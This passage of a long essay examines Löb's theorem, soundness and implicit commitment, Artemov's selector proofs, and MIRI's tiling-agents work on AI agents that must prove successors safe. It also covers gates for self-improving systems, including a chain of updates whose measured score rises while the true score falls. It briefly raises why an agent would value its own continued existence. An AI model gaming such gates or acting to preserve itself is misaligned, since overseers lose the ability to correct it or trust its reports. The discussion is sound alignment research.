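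Others think we are entitled to believe in soundness without any argument, much as Wright thinks we are entitled to trust basic rules of inference. Horsten and Leigh's *Truth is Simple* (2017) claims such an entitlement to soundness principles in general. Horsten's *On Reflection* (2021) analyses how someone who accepts a theory can come to a warranted belief in its consistency without justifying that belief. Halbach objects that proofs of soundness are not trivial and people have made bad mistakes even in formulating systems of logic. He would not accept Horsten's route in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam.

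A third possibility is that a person declines the commitment. Dean's examples are philosophical views that justify one theory and nothing stronger. William Tait held that finitist mathematics, which avoids completed infinite totalities, is exactly what Primitive Recursive Arithmetic proves. On this view, a finitist who accepted that the theory was consistent would have gone beyond finitism. Daniel Isaacson gave PA a similar status. Dean calls such theories epistemically stable, and Colclough (2024) regards their existence as incompatible with the thesis. Brauer answers that Tait's finitist cannot recognise any description of the whole theory as a description of what they accept. He concedes that Isaacson's view, if correct, refutes the thesis in its fully general form, and defends a slightly weaker version.

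*The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2019) offers a compromise in which everyone who accepts a theory has certain core commitments, and any further commitments depend on why they accept it. *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* (Castaldo and Głowacki) examines the commitments of people who accept a theory only as a useful instrument.

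Halbach has become much more sceptical since 2011. In March 2026 he suggested that "implicit commitment is a delusion". He thinks people quickly assume that their theory describes a structure, or adopt a theory of truth for it, and put together an informal proof of soundness. They then forget the extra assumptions and think soundness was implicit in the theory all along.

Halbach also gives an example in which following the supposed commitment leads to inconsistency. It starts from PA with a word "true" and axioms such as that the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not. These axioms apply even to sentences that contain the word "true". The theory proves nothing new about numbers and looks reasonable. Halbach then adds an axiom that everything the theory proves is true, does the same for the resulting theory, and keeps going. Every arithmetical statement proved at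 a finite stage is true, but the stage after all the finite ones, ω+1, is inconsistent. Halbach does not regard this as a refutation, since a defender of the thesis could reply that the original theory was unreasonable. It would then be hard to say what makes a theory reasonable.

PA has no word for "true", so it does not face this trouble. Still, Halbach's diagnosis fits the arguments above well, because each of them adds something to accepting PA. The addition is usually slight, and someone who thinks of PA as describing the natural numbers has probably made it already. This explains why refusing to believe that PA is sound seems so odd, even though that belief is not part of PA. *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Heck 2025) finds the arguments it considers for the thesis unconvincing, and proposes treating a soundness proof as an explanation of why the soundness schema is true,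 not as an attempt to justify it.

### Artemov's proof of consistency

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he argues that this consistency is an infinite series of claims: that 0 does not encode a proof of "0 = 1", that 1 does not, and so on. He finds this view in David Hilbert, who wanted a consistency proof to provide an operation on derivations and a proof that the operation always succeeds.

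Artemov calls a proof of this kind a selector proof. It consists of a program that takes any number n and produces a PA proof of the nth claim, together with a PA proof that the program always succeeds. His program for consistency takes a derivation and works as follows:

1. It finds a limit on how complex the formulas in the derivation are.
2. It chooses a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, PA cannot define truth for all its sentences at once, but it can do so for each level of complexity.
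3. It proves that the axioms in the derivation are true by this definition and that the rules preserve truth, so every line is true.
4. It proves that "0 = 1" is not true by this definition, and concludes that the derivation does not contain it.

PA proves that this works for every derivation, but still does not prove ¬□(0 = 1). As with Goodstein's theorem, PA proves each instance and proves that it can do so, without proving the general statement. More complex derivations need more complex definitions of truth, so no finite set of PA's axioms is enough for all the program's proofs. Gadsby showed that if a finite set were enough, PA would prove the general statement too.

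Artemov (2026) points out in *Provability of Consistency* that mathematicians already accept proofs like this. For example, they say that PA proves the principle of complete induction, although the principle covers infinitely many formulas and PA proves a separate sentence for each. This is a good reason to take selector proofs seriously. However, PA has no single sentence that expresses complete induction for all formulas, whereas it does seem to have one for consistency.

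Artemov thinks this appearance is misleading. PA's axioms have unintended models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and in some of these models an extra number counts as the code of a proof of "0 = 1". He concludes that ¬□(0 = 1) is stronger than consistency, because it also rules out these spurious proofs. But "every number" in arithmetic normally means every ordinary number, and on that reading ¬□(0 = 1) is true exactly when PA is consistent. The unintended models explain why PA cannot prove it. If they also changed its meaning, they would change the meaning of every general statement in arithmetic, including Goodstein's theorem.

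Another objection comes from a much simpler program, which Artemov describes. Given a number, the program checks whether the number encodes a proof of "0 = 1". If it doesn't, the program writes out the check as a proof of that fact. If it does, the program uses the contradiction to prove that it doesn't. PA proves that this program always succeeds, but nobody would take that as evidence that PA is consistent. Artemov agrees, and requires a selector proof of consistency to formalise an informal argument that is already convincing. This requirement calls for informal judgement, but he replies that logicians who rely on Gödel's theorem also use such judgement when they reject Rosser's formula as an expression of provability.

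That reply is reasonable, but it means that the formal part of the proof contributes little. Gadsby, who takes no side on whether Artemov has proved consistency, shows that PA has a selector proof that every number has a given checkable property exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then every number has the property". For the consistency of PA, this statement is trivial, because it says that if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent. Gadsby's result also explains a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently in 2019. PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA with ¬□(0 = 1) as an added axiom, because PA does not prove that this larger theory is consistent if PA is.

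Any assurance must therefore come from the informal argument, which relies on the axioms of PA. Artemov says that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust the theory. His claim to have eliminated the endless series of stronger theories is right in one sense, since his program certifies each derivation without new axioms. He concludes that logic does not prevent AI systems from verifying their own reasoning. A system that worked in PA could certify any particular derivation it had produced, but it could not derive the single statement that none of its derivations, past or future, ends in a contradiction.

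## The agent that must prove its successor safe

An agent that builds another agent relies on derivations that do not exist yet, so it cannot certify them one at a time. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that must prove a successor safe before building it. They called a design "tiling" if its agents can approve successors of the same design without limit, as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size. Löb's theorem prevents this in the simplest version.

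### A parent and a child

In the model, a parent agent can build a child agent that has the same goal. An agent that rewrites its own program is a special case, in which the child is the rewritten agent. Parent and child are both proof-based, meaning that each takes an action only after proving the action safe. A safe action will either meet the goal or leave things undisturbed. An agent that finds no useful proof may therefore do nothing.

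Suppose the task is to write two numbers with sum 8 and product 12 into two registers, which are places in a computer's memory that each hold a number. The agents earn 20 dollars if the registers end up right, earn nothing if the registers are untouched, and lose 1,000 dollars if the registers end up wrong. Writing 2 and 6 or doing nothing is safe, but writing 3 and 5 is not, because their product is 15.

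One part of the child suggests actions and searches for proofs by any method. A much simpler part checks each proof and lets the child act only if the proof is correct. To know that the child acts only on correct proofs, the parent needs to understand only the checker.

This matters because a parent should not have to know in advance exactly what its child will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if the parent could work out the child's action in every situation, the child would not be any smarter. They contrast verifying that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, which existing methods might do, with verifying an artificial general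 that has to run an entire war. A single agent faces the same problem with its own thoughts. In an example from LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, a chess-player deciding whether to think for another minute cannot predict what it will think, but it would not bother if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted proof because an agent might change its program a great many times, and small risks of catastrophe would accumulate. If each change carries an independent risk of one in a thousand, the agent has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand changes. Testing each change on sample problems leaves this kind of risk, but a correct proof from true axioms does not, however many changes the agent makes. Yudkowsky therefore thought that something like proof might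 suit certain changes at early stages, since a computer chip is a highly predictable environment.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the model is very far from a realistic AI. He compared it to a description of perfect chess with unlimited computing power, and argued that someone who can't give even that description has little hope of building a real chess program. A commenter objected that a self-improving AI might just as well resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions, so work on any one model would probably turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model at least lets people state exactly what it lacks. That is a good reason to study the model, but it doesn't show that systems which prove nothing before acting will run into the same obstacle.

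### The blocked step

Let S(b) be the sentence that if the child takes action b, the registers end up right or untouched. For simplicity, suppose the child takes at most one action. The parent would like to reason as follows about every action b open to the child, with □ standing for provability in the child's theory:

| Line | The parent's conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the child takes b, its checker has accepted a proof of S(b) | the child's design |
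| 2 | If the child takes b, then □S(b) | line 1 |
| 3 | If □S(b), then S(b) | soundness of the child's theory |
| 4 | If the child takes b, then S(b) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | If the child takes b, the registers end up right or untouched | line 4 and the meaning of S(b) |
| 6 | If the child takes no action, the registers are untouched | the child's design |
| 7 | Building the child is safe | lines 5 and 6 |

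At line 3 the parent infers "this action is safe" from "the child has proved this action safe". If the child uses the parent's own theory, this step is an instance of the soundness schema for that theory. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove the instance only if it can prove S(b) without relying on the child. Soares and Fallenstein would like the parent to reason, informally, that its successor reasons much as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound.

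In the register task, the child must prove that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12 before it writes x and y. Suppose that both agents use PA, and that the parent could prove, for all x and y, that if PA proves these two equations, then they are true. This includes the case where x is 3 and y is 5. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that 3 × 5 = 12, and would be inconsistent. So the parent cannot prove this case. It can easily work out that the child should not write 3 and 5, but it cannot prove that the child will never find a proof permitting it to.

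If the child's search has a limit, the parent could run that search in advance, but then it would be doing the child's work. For these registers, the parent could also give the child a checker that adds and multiplies the numbers instead of checking a proof. The example stands in for tasks that have no such simple test, such as deciding whether another program is safe to build.

A parent with PA+1 can approve a child with PA. If PA proved that a wrong pair was right, it would also prove the pair's real sum and product, and so contradict itself. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so the parent can conclude that PA never proves a wrong pair right. When the safety claims are more complicated than a calculation, the parent may need the corresponding instances of the soundness schema, or the uniform version if there are infinitely many possible actions.

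The obstacle arises even without a separate checker. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes a sequence of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. Ideally, they all continue. Each agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action for which PA proves that the payoff is at least that high. Suppose the next agent first checks whether exploding has a high payoff. It will explode if it finds a proof of this false claim. No such proof exists, but PA cannot prove that, because PA cannot prove any sentence to be unprovable in PA. An agent working in PA therefore cannot prove that continuing is safe, even though all the agents use the same sound theory.

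### Chains that run out

If a parent's theory proves the whole soundness schema for its child's theory, the child's theory must be weaker. Whenever the child's theory proves φ, the parent's theory can verify the proof, so it proves □φ and therefore φ. The parent can thus prove everything the child can, and also the child's soundness, which the child cannot prove. Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, a proof-based agent of this plain design can approve only successors with weaker theories than its own.

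A parent that uses T+n, the nth theory in the series that starts from T, can approve a child with T+(n−1) or anything lower in the series. Suppose that in the register task the first agent cannot reach the registers. It has to build a machine that is closer to them, which may have to build another, and only the last machine can write the numbers. Suppose also that no agent may use a theory weaker than PA. If the first agent has PA+2 and the registers are two builds away, the task succeeds:

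| Agent | Theory | What it proves safe | Why it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | PA+2 | building the child | its axioms include the soundness schema for PA+1 |
| Child | PA+1 | building the grandchild | its axioms include the soundness schema for PA |
| Grandchild | PA | writing 2 and 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12 |

These proofs guarantee only that the registers will not end up wrong. To be sure of the 20 dollars, the parent would also have to prove that its descendants will find the proofs they need and act on them.

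If the registers are three builds away, the grandchild would have to approve a great-grandchild that also uses PA, which it cannot do. It stops, the registers stay untouched, and the agents earn nothing, even though a great-grandchild with PA would have written 2 and 6.

The rule against theories weaker than PA is necessary because PA can prove the soundness of some of them, such as theories with only finitely many of its induction axioms. Without the rule, the grandchild could build a weaker machine that could still check 2 + 6 and 2 × 6. The chain could continue this way for a while, but its members would be able to prove less and less arithmetic.

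Starting higher in the series gives a longer chain. An agent with PA+1,000,000 can have a million generations of descendants, though if it changed its program once a second, it would use them up in less than twelve days. An agent can also start with T+ω, which combines the soundness schemas of all the finite stages. But its child must use T+n for some finite n, which allows only n more generations. An agent with T+(ω+1) can have a child with T+ω, whose own child must then use T+n for some finite n. However high the chain starts, each generation has a smaller ordinal than the last. A decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, which is also why every Goodstein sequence ends.

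In practice, an agent might easily postpone running out. An agent with T+ω could build a child with T+10¹⁰⁰, which allows more changes than any machine is likely to make. The more serious problem is that each child proves less than its parent. If the theories use the uniform schema, for example, an agent with PA+1 can prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, but its child with PA cannot. It is also strange that an agent with a huge number of generations left can approve weaker successors but not an exact copy of itself.

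### Four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a design that meets four requirements:

- Unlimited tiling: an agent can begin a chain of successors that has no last member, and in which no theory falls below a fixed strength.
- Coherent general belief: an agent that believes it would accept every instance of a general statement also accepts the general statement.
- Trust in its own program: an agent can rely on conclusions that it knows its program would reach.
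- Equal trust in outside copies: an agent trusts another agent that runs the same program as much as it trusts itself.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains the last three using a machine, M, that may perform an action only after proving some sentence A. Suppose M builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can conclude that A is provable, but it cannot conclude A. It has to get the proof from the assistant and check every line, although it knows the check will succeed.

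M can have the same trouble with its own proofs. It may have a short proof that A is provable, and even a program that would certainly write out the proof of A given enough time and memory, but the proof may be too long for any real machine to write. M has then proved that its own theory proves A, but is still not allowed to act.

Weaver points out that a small change to M's instructions deals with both cases. M may perform the action after proving either A or □A. M does not have to prove that its theory is sound, because the person who wrote the instructions has decided to trust the theory.

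Coherent general belief is harder. Weaver had earlier complained about a reasoner that could prove each case of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself. He takes coherence here to require that whenever a theory proves "for every n, □A(n)", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". No consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a machine can recognise meets this requirement. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of "0 = 1" in the theory. The theory proves "for every n, □A(n)" by the reasoning behind the trivial program that Artemov refused to count as evidence of consistency. If it met the requirement, it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

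Letting M act on □A does not help here, because M has not proved that the general statement is provable. It also does not help when M proves only "A or □A". M ought to be able to act whichever half is true, but it may have proved neither. Telling M to ignore the provability symbols altogether would lead it to accept false statements. For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves "0 = 1". Without the provability symbols, this becomes the false statement that if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1.

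Building a child that acts independently raises a further difficulty, because M has to approve in advance every judgement the child might make, rather than accept one report from an assistant. Suppose M knows that the child will act, but only after proving that its action meets the goal. M can then prove that if it builds the child, it will be provable that the goal is met. If we allow M to act on this weaker conclusion, whoever built M can prove only that it will be provable that it is provable that the goal is met. The condition gets weaker with each earlier generation, so the chain has the same problem as before, with layers of provability in place of theories.

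Weaver suggests avoiding this by letting the child think but not act, which makes it just another assistant. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its program it may rewrite. That might be a sensible precaution, but it defeats much of the purpose of building the child.

### Safe successors that a gate rejects

A parent that approves or rejects successors is an example of what *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls a gate. In current systems that propose changes to themselves, the gate is more often a set of tests or another AI model than a proof checker. The paper cites the Löbian obstacle as related work and asks whether any gate can approve every real improvement and no other change.

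No gate, meaning a program that decides whether a candidate may replace the present program, can approve every improvement and reject everything else if it must always reach a decision and the candidates may be any programs at all. Suppose the present program outputs 0, and a program counts as better if it outputs 1. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on its own text. If the gate approves the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has approved a program that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way.

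Letting the gate toss coins does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. A program could work through every sequence of tosses, calculate how likely the gate is to approve, and use that probability to decide without tossing coins.

This limit is much easier to accept than the Löbian obstacle. A gate that rejects everything never approves a bad change, and a proof-based parent with a sound theory never approves an unsafe child, though both reject some good candidates. Most designers would not mind rejecting the contrived candidate in the proof, which is good only if the gate rejects it. But Löb's theorem implies that the parent also rejects an exact copy of itself, which nobody designed to defeat it.

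Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting how long the gate runs each candidate and how many candidates it tests. The gate can then test every candidate, but it measures only how well they do within the limit. They construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. Löb's theorem doesn't stop such a chain, because the gate never has to establish that its successors are really better.

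### The problem in later research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, hosted two of the workshops at which he and others developed the 2013 results. Its 2014 research agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists the Löbian obstacle as a distinct technical problem. The problem is how agents can become highly confident in agents that reason in similar ways without running into paradoxes of self-reference. It falls under "Vingean reflection", reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, which is one of four topics in the agenda's section on making agents reliable. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a separate paper on Vingean reflection by the same two researchers, and MIRI presented the topic as one part of ensuring that a self-improving agent remains aligned with human interests.

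Soares and Fallenstein started with formal logic because engineers use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and an agent might do the same before a dangerous change to itself. They did not expect practical agents to reason mainly by formal logic, but they reported that many of the obstacles carry over to early systems that combine logic with probability.

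Moving from proofs to probabilities also makes checking harder. A correct proof that an action is safe stays correct whatever else the agent learns, but new information can weaken evidence that an action is probably good. A checker that sees only the evidence attached to a suggestion may therefore approve an action that the agent's full information counts against. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason why separating searching from checking does not work for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes.

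MIRI researchers later placed the problem within the study of embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent's future self belongs to its environment, and building a successor is not deeply different from keeping its own goals over time. The researchers grouped this with other problems of delegating to a more capable agent, including how to give it the right goals when the original agent cannot state them exactly. They stressed that the known results covered little, since most were about agents that, like the one in the register task, aim only for a good-enough outcome.

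Demski's *Seeking collaborators* (2024) describes the tiling problem as the question of when one agent will deliberately modify another, usually its own later self, or, more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) applies this to people deciding whether to trust an AI, and to an AI that must let people correct it or shut it down. The paper says that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for the logical version of the problem, and studies agents that maximise expected utility instead. It cites Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes one proof that tiling is impossible, but, as the paper notes, Armstrong did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles.

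## When a reasoner needs the general claim that its rules are sound

A proof-based parent gets stuck on the general claim that whatever its child proves safe is safe, while Achilles gets stuck on the much narrower claim that a single conclusion follows from two premises. In both cases someone can keep adding claims forever, but the additions have very different effects.

### What each regress adds

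| Series | What each step adds | What the addition achieves | Where the series ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll's premises | a true conditional from all the premises so far to Z | nothing new, since Z already followed from A and B | nowhere, though a reasoner who uses the rule never has to start it |
| PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on | the soundness schema for the theory before | new theorems, including the consistency of the theory before | nowhere, since every theory in it still fails to prove its own soundness |
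| A theory with its own soundness schema | the schema for the very theory that results | a proof of every sentence | at the first step, in inconsistency |

Adding Carroll's conditionals as premises makes nothing new provable, because a reasoner who can derive Z from A and B can already prove C without any premises. The reasoner supposes A and B, derives Z, and concludes that if A and B are true, so is Z. D, E and the rest can be proved the same way.

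Some instances of the soundness schema also add nothing to PA, since PA already proves the instance for each of its own theorems. The schema strengthens PA only through its instances for sentences that PA does not prove, such as "0 = 1".

A reasoner can use the claim that φ is true if provable when it has no proof of φ but has learned that one exists or expects that one will exist. It has no use for the claim once it has proved φ.

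Both regresses involve the difference between using a rule and asserting that it is sound. Carroll's tortoise asserts that the rule is sound but doesn't use it, so its trouble would end if it started to infer. PA already infers with its rules but cannot prove that they are sound. This limitation matters to an agent only when the agent needs the soundness of its rules as a premise.

### Drawing an inference

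In the register task, an agent that works in PA calculates that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and concludes that it is safe to write 2 and 6. Every line of this derivation is about numbers or registers, and none states that PA is sound or that anyone has proved anything. The agent could produce the same lines in a language that cannot express provability. It does need a process that carries out the steps, and it has one. *Created Already In Motion* calls such a process a dynamic.

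Adding the general claim as a premise would not make the conclusion any safer. If PA is sound, the registers end up right without it. If PA is unsound, the premise is false, and the agent still takes the same faulty steps while also holding a false belief about them.

### A proof that someone else has

Benja Fallenstein wrote *Naturalistic trust among AIs* at the start of a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It describes an AI that reasons in PA and comes across an automated theorem prover. The AI establishes that the prover also uses PA and displays a statement only after proving it. The prover then displays a lemma that would be very useful to the AI. Like Weaver's machine M with its assistant, the AI can prove that the lemma has a proof, but it cannot use the lemma until it has fetched and checked that proof.

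A commenter asked how the AI having a proof could differ from it only knowing that one exists, since a proof that something is provable seems as good as a proof. The answer was that PA proves A exactly when it proves □A, but in general it proves neither A → □A nor □A → A.

The workshop discussed a fuller version of Weaver's remedy for M. The AI may act once it has proved that an action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that it is provable, and so on for any number of layers. Suppose the AI has proved that the lemma implies that action X is safe. It can prove that this implication is provable and, from the display, that the lemma is provable. It can therefore prove that the safety of X is provable, so it may take the action without asserting the lemma.

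Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had the same doubt about this. Suppose the outside prover also follows the relaxed standard and displays a statement whenever it has found a proof with any number of layers. If it does not display the number of layers, the AI can establish only that the lemma is provable with some number of them. None of the AI's instructions covers that case, so it still does not trust a prover that reasons exactly as it does.

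Fallenstein's parable suggests that the AI may be right to hold back. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem, and you ask her for the proof. She learned the theorem from her thesis adviser, who uses the same system of reasoning as she does and never states a theorem without checking it. The adviser learned it from her own adviser, and so on without end, because history in this world has no beginning. Each mathematician made sure that the previous one was reliable. When you complain that nobody has ever proved the theorem, the young mathematician replies that infinitely many people have, each in a slightly different way, because each proof cites a different adviser.

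The theorem has reached her as the sugar reached Anne, through an endless chain of borrowers. According to Fallenstein, PA does not permit this because someone reasoning in PA can accept a theorem on such grounds only from someone with a weaker system. The advisers' systems would have to get weaker going back along the chain, and the chain would have to stop at someone who had actually proved the theorem. Fallenstein had no formal proof of this but was fairly sure that one could be found. If the advisers used a theory that contains its own soundness schema, their systems would not have to get weaker. They could then pass down the "theorem" that 0 = 1, and one could turn their story into a formal proof that the theory is inconsistent.

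Weaver's layers also stop the chain, and they let every adviser use PA. Each adviser has to state the number of layers along with the theorem. Someone who learns the theorem from an adviser who gives the number 1,584 can pass it on only with a number of at least 1,585. The number falls by at least one with each step back and cannot fall below zero, so somebody at most 1,585 steps back proved the theorem itself. This is why the AI can use a display that includes the number but not one that leaves it out.

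Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that only an infinitely old world could contain such a chain. Fallenstein's answer was that PA and set theory can describe infinite worlds using standard mathematics, so a rule that would fail in such a world may produce a contradiction even if the real world is finite. This defends the parable well as a test for formal systems, whether or not it works as a story about advisers.

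Other objections concerned its use. Real theorem provers make mistakes, and one commenter thought that even a tiny chance of error would ruin both the problem and Weaver's solution. Fallenstein agreed that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities, but said that nobody then understood well how to assign them to logical statements. An AI might also use ordinary deduction about another AI's source code and keep the probabilities for the hardware. Another commenter proposed trusting a borrowed statement less the more times it has been passed on, and occasionally asking for the actual proof. This deals with the case of the advisers. If each link is 99% reliable, a report that has passed through 50 links has about a 60% chance of being intact, and one that has passed through infinitely many has no chance.

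One commenter doubted that there was a problem, arguing that people and machines err and that a reasoner that wants to treat its own conclusions and a colleague's alike can doubt both equally. This gives equal trust, but the agents in the model act only on proof, so they cannot use a conclusion they merely find likely.

An agent can also be in this position with its own past work. In a commenter's example, an AI on a laptop finds a proof of X, saves a note that a proof of X exists, and shuts down. When it restarts, it finds the note. The commenter asked whether the note counts as the AI's own reasoning or as that of another AI with the same program. Someone might also have planted it. If the AI believes X on Saturday because it believed X on Friday, and believed it on Friday because it believed it on Thursday, its past selves form the same kind of chain as the line of advisers.

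Demski and colleagues treat an agent's memory as part of what it observes. This seems the right way to view the note, which is evidence that a proof exists, just as the prover's display is. The designer can avoid the difficulty by having the program save X itself in its list of theorems, so that after a restart it uses X like any other line. The program then relies on its memory without a premise that its memory is reliable, though the planted note would do more harm with this design.

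A similar arrangement would work for outside machines. One commenter wanted to state the problem in terms of programs, without using provability. Henry Rice's theorem implies that no program can always tell whether two other programs behave alike, but a program can recognise some programs that behave as it does, such as those whose text is identical to its own. A designer could have the program accept whatever those programs report. The commenter admitted that this assumes working hardware and no bugs.

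The AI would therefore need at most one instance of the soundness schema for the lemma on the display. It needs none if it obtains the proof, or if its designer has given it a rule for using reports.

### Deduce or guess

The prover case concerns one lemma at a time, but *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, a post on LessWrong, raises the question for everything an agent deduces. In the post, an AI lives in a fixed world that it can describe completely, so anything it wants to know is a mathematical question. It answers these questions with a deduction engine that uses energy. It could free that energy for something else by replacing the engine with a program that labels statements true or false more or less at random. We would like the engine to show that it is worth keeping, but it cannot prove that it never proves anything false.

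A commenter thought the answer was straightforward. The AI decides by deducing the result of each option and choosing the best. It can deduce that the random program would make its later decisions random, and random decisions almost never turn out best, so it keeps the engine. It shows its trust in the engine by using it, without having to prove the engine consistent.

The poster replied with an example in which the AI must open one of two boxes. Its engine deduces that it will get a nickel if it opens box A and die if it opens box B, so it opens box A. Before consulting the engine, the AI could have asked whether to use it for such choices or save energy by guessing. The poster thought that calling the engine useful meant claiming that if the engine deduces that box A is better, then box A is better. By Löb's theorem, an engine that proved this conditional would also prove that box A is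 better, whatever was in the boxes.

The commenter was not satisfied. The AI just deduces what will happen when choosing between the boxes, but when choosing between deducing and guessing, it apparently has to prove that its engine is useful before deducing what will happen. The commenter asked why it should use two different procedures and how it knows when to use each. The exchange ended without an answer.

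The commenter seems right about boxes that the AI can already reason about. If the AI can work out that its engine will recommend box A and that box A holds a nickel, it can deduce that keeping the engine leads to a nickel, while guessing leads to death about half the time. It can reach this conclusion without the claim that the engine is reliable, but only by doing the deduction it was trying to avoid.

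The poster's case is stronger for boxes that the AI will meet tomorrow and knows nothing about today. The AI can't deduce what they contain, and it doesn't know which one the engine will recommend. To prove that the engine will choose well, it needs a conditional for each possible recommendation: if the engine proves that box A is better, then A is better, and likewise for box B. If the engine proved both conditionals, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that each box is better than the other. It can consistently prove one of the conditionals once it has proved that the box in question is better, but by then the conditional is no longer useful.

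Another commenter suggested that comparing the engine with the random program might be enough. The engine can prove that the random program accepts some false statements but cannot prove this about itself, so the random program is at least as bad. The poster answered that deduction uses energy, and an engine that is merely no worse than guessing is not worth running. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the engine may accept false statements even if it cannot prove that it does.

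The poster hoped to weaken the claim by adding a few "probably"s. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow it will give some statement a probability of 80%. If it considers itself well calibrated, it gives a 40% probability to both having this opinion tomorrow and the statement being true. When the later opinion is certainty, this becomes the belief that if the AI is certain of the statement, the statement is true, and Löb's theorem again seems to apply. The poster wondered whether a small margin of error would avoid this, and settled on 0.01 after a commenter pointed out that the original margin worked badly for small probabilities. Someone objected that an agent with this margin would always enter lotteries, since it would put its chance of winning at around half a percent. The reply was that the margin limits only what the agent can prove about its accuracy, and need not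 change its estimate of the odds.

Such an idea was hard to make precise. Christiano brought one version to a MIRI workshop, and according to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the four participants spent a week proving that one variant after another failed. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that worked.

*Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* states the worry more starkly, asking why an agent that cannot formally trust its own reasoning should even believe that its continued existence is valuable. The commenter's method gives a partial answer. An agent can value its existence for the sake of particular things it can already deduce it will do, but it has more difficulty with actions that will depend on conclusions it has not yet reached.

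### A successor whose proofs do not exist yet

A parent that builds a child faces the same problem as with tomorrow's boxes, on a much larger scale. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains why the parent seems to need the whole soundness schema. The parent does not know what the child will prove. On the most pessimistic assumption, the child could prove any formula in the language, so the parent needs the schema's instance for every formula.

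The post calls the pessimistic assumption problematic, and the need for the general claim does largely depend on it. If the parent knew that the child would assert only one of ten statements, it would need just ten instances of the schema, though the parent could get those instances only by proving the ten statements itself.

The parent also can't use the remedies that worked for the theorem prover. It can't ask for a copy of a proof that nobody has written. Weaver's numbers don't help directly, because the parent has to approve the child before any number appears on a display. A commenter on the parable thought the advisers' problem would be easy to solve if the first adviser proved theorems in some fixed system and each later adviser accepted the previous one's word as an axiom. But the commenter recognised that this is trust in ancestors, while a parent has to trust its descendants, however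 many generations there are. The commenter suspected that the difficulty came from how MIRI set up the problem, not from anything fundamental about agents.

Here the parent needs the general claim as a premise, because its argument can't be completed otherwise. A designer could instead give the parent a rule that permits it to build any child that uses the parent's theory. The parent would then build the child without having proved it safe, and the designer would have made that judgement for it.

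Abram Demski made a similar distinction in discussing the problem of the criterion, the old puzzle that we need a test to tell which beliefs are true, but need some true beliefs to tell whether the test is any good. Demski regarded the regress of justifications as a warning against naive assumptions about justification, which contradict one another when written down. A reasoner can know things without first knowing how it knows them. It is already a machine of some kind and will keep running as it has been unless something interferes, so it does not lose its knowledge by failing to justify it.

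Demski argued that an agent that can rewrite itself is in a different position, because it really might lose knowledge that it cannot justify. A person who finds no answer to the tortoise will still reason by modus ponens, but the AI with the deduction engine could delete its engine. The formal model in *Understanding Trust* can represent this difference, since Demski and colleagues separate an agent's self-modifying actions from all its other actions. Demski thought that accepting some chance of error largely solves the problem, because Löb's theorem has no counterpart for probabilities.

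How much an agent could lose also depends on what it does when it has no proof. Suppose one AI changes a part of itself only after proving that the change is safe, and another keeps a part only after proving that the part is useful. Neither can prove that its engine is sound. The first keeps its engine because it has no proof that replacing it with the random program is safe. The second deletes its engine because it has no proof that the engine is useful. The parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model follows the first policy, so it keeps all its knowledge.

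This protection works only if staying the same counts as doing nothing. An agent might instead treat itself a minute from now as another successor it has to approve. It would then need the general claim to carry on unchanged, and it would have no safe option while it looked for a proof.

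## Failure of performance or unmet demand for proof

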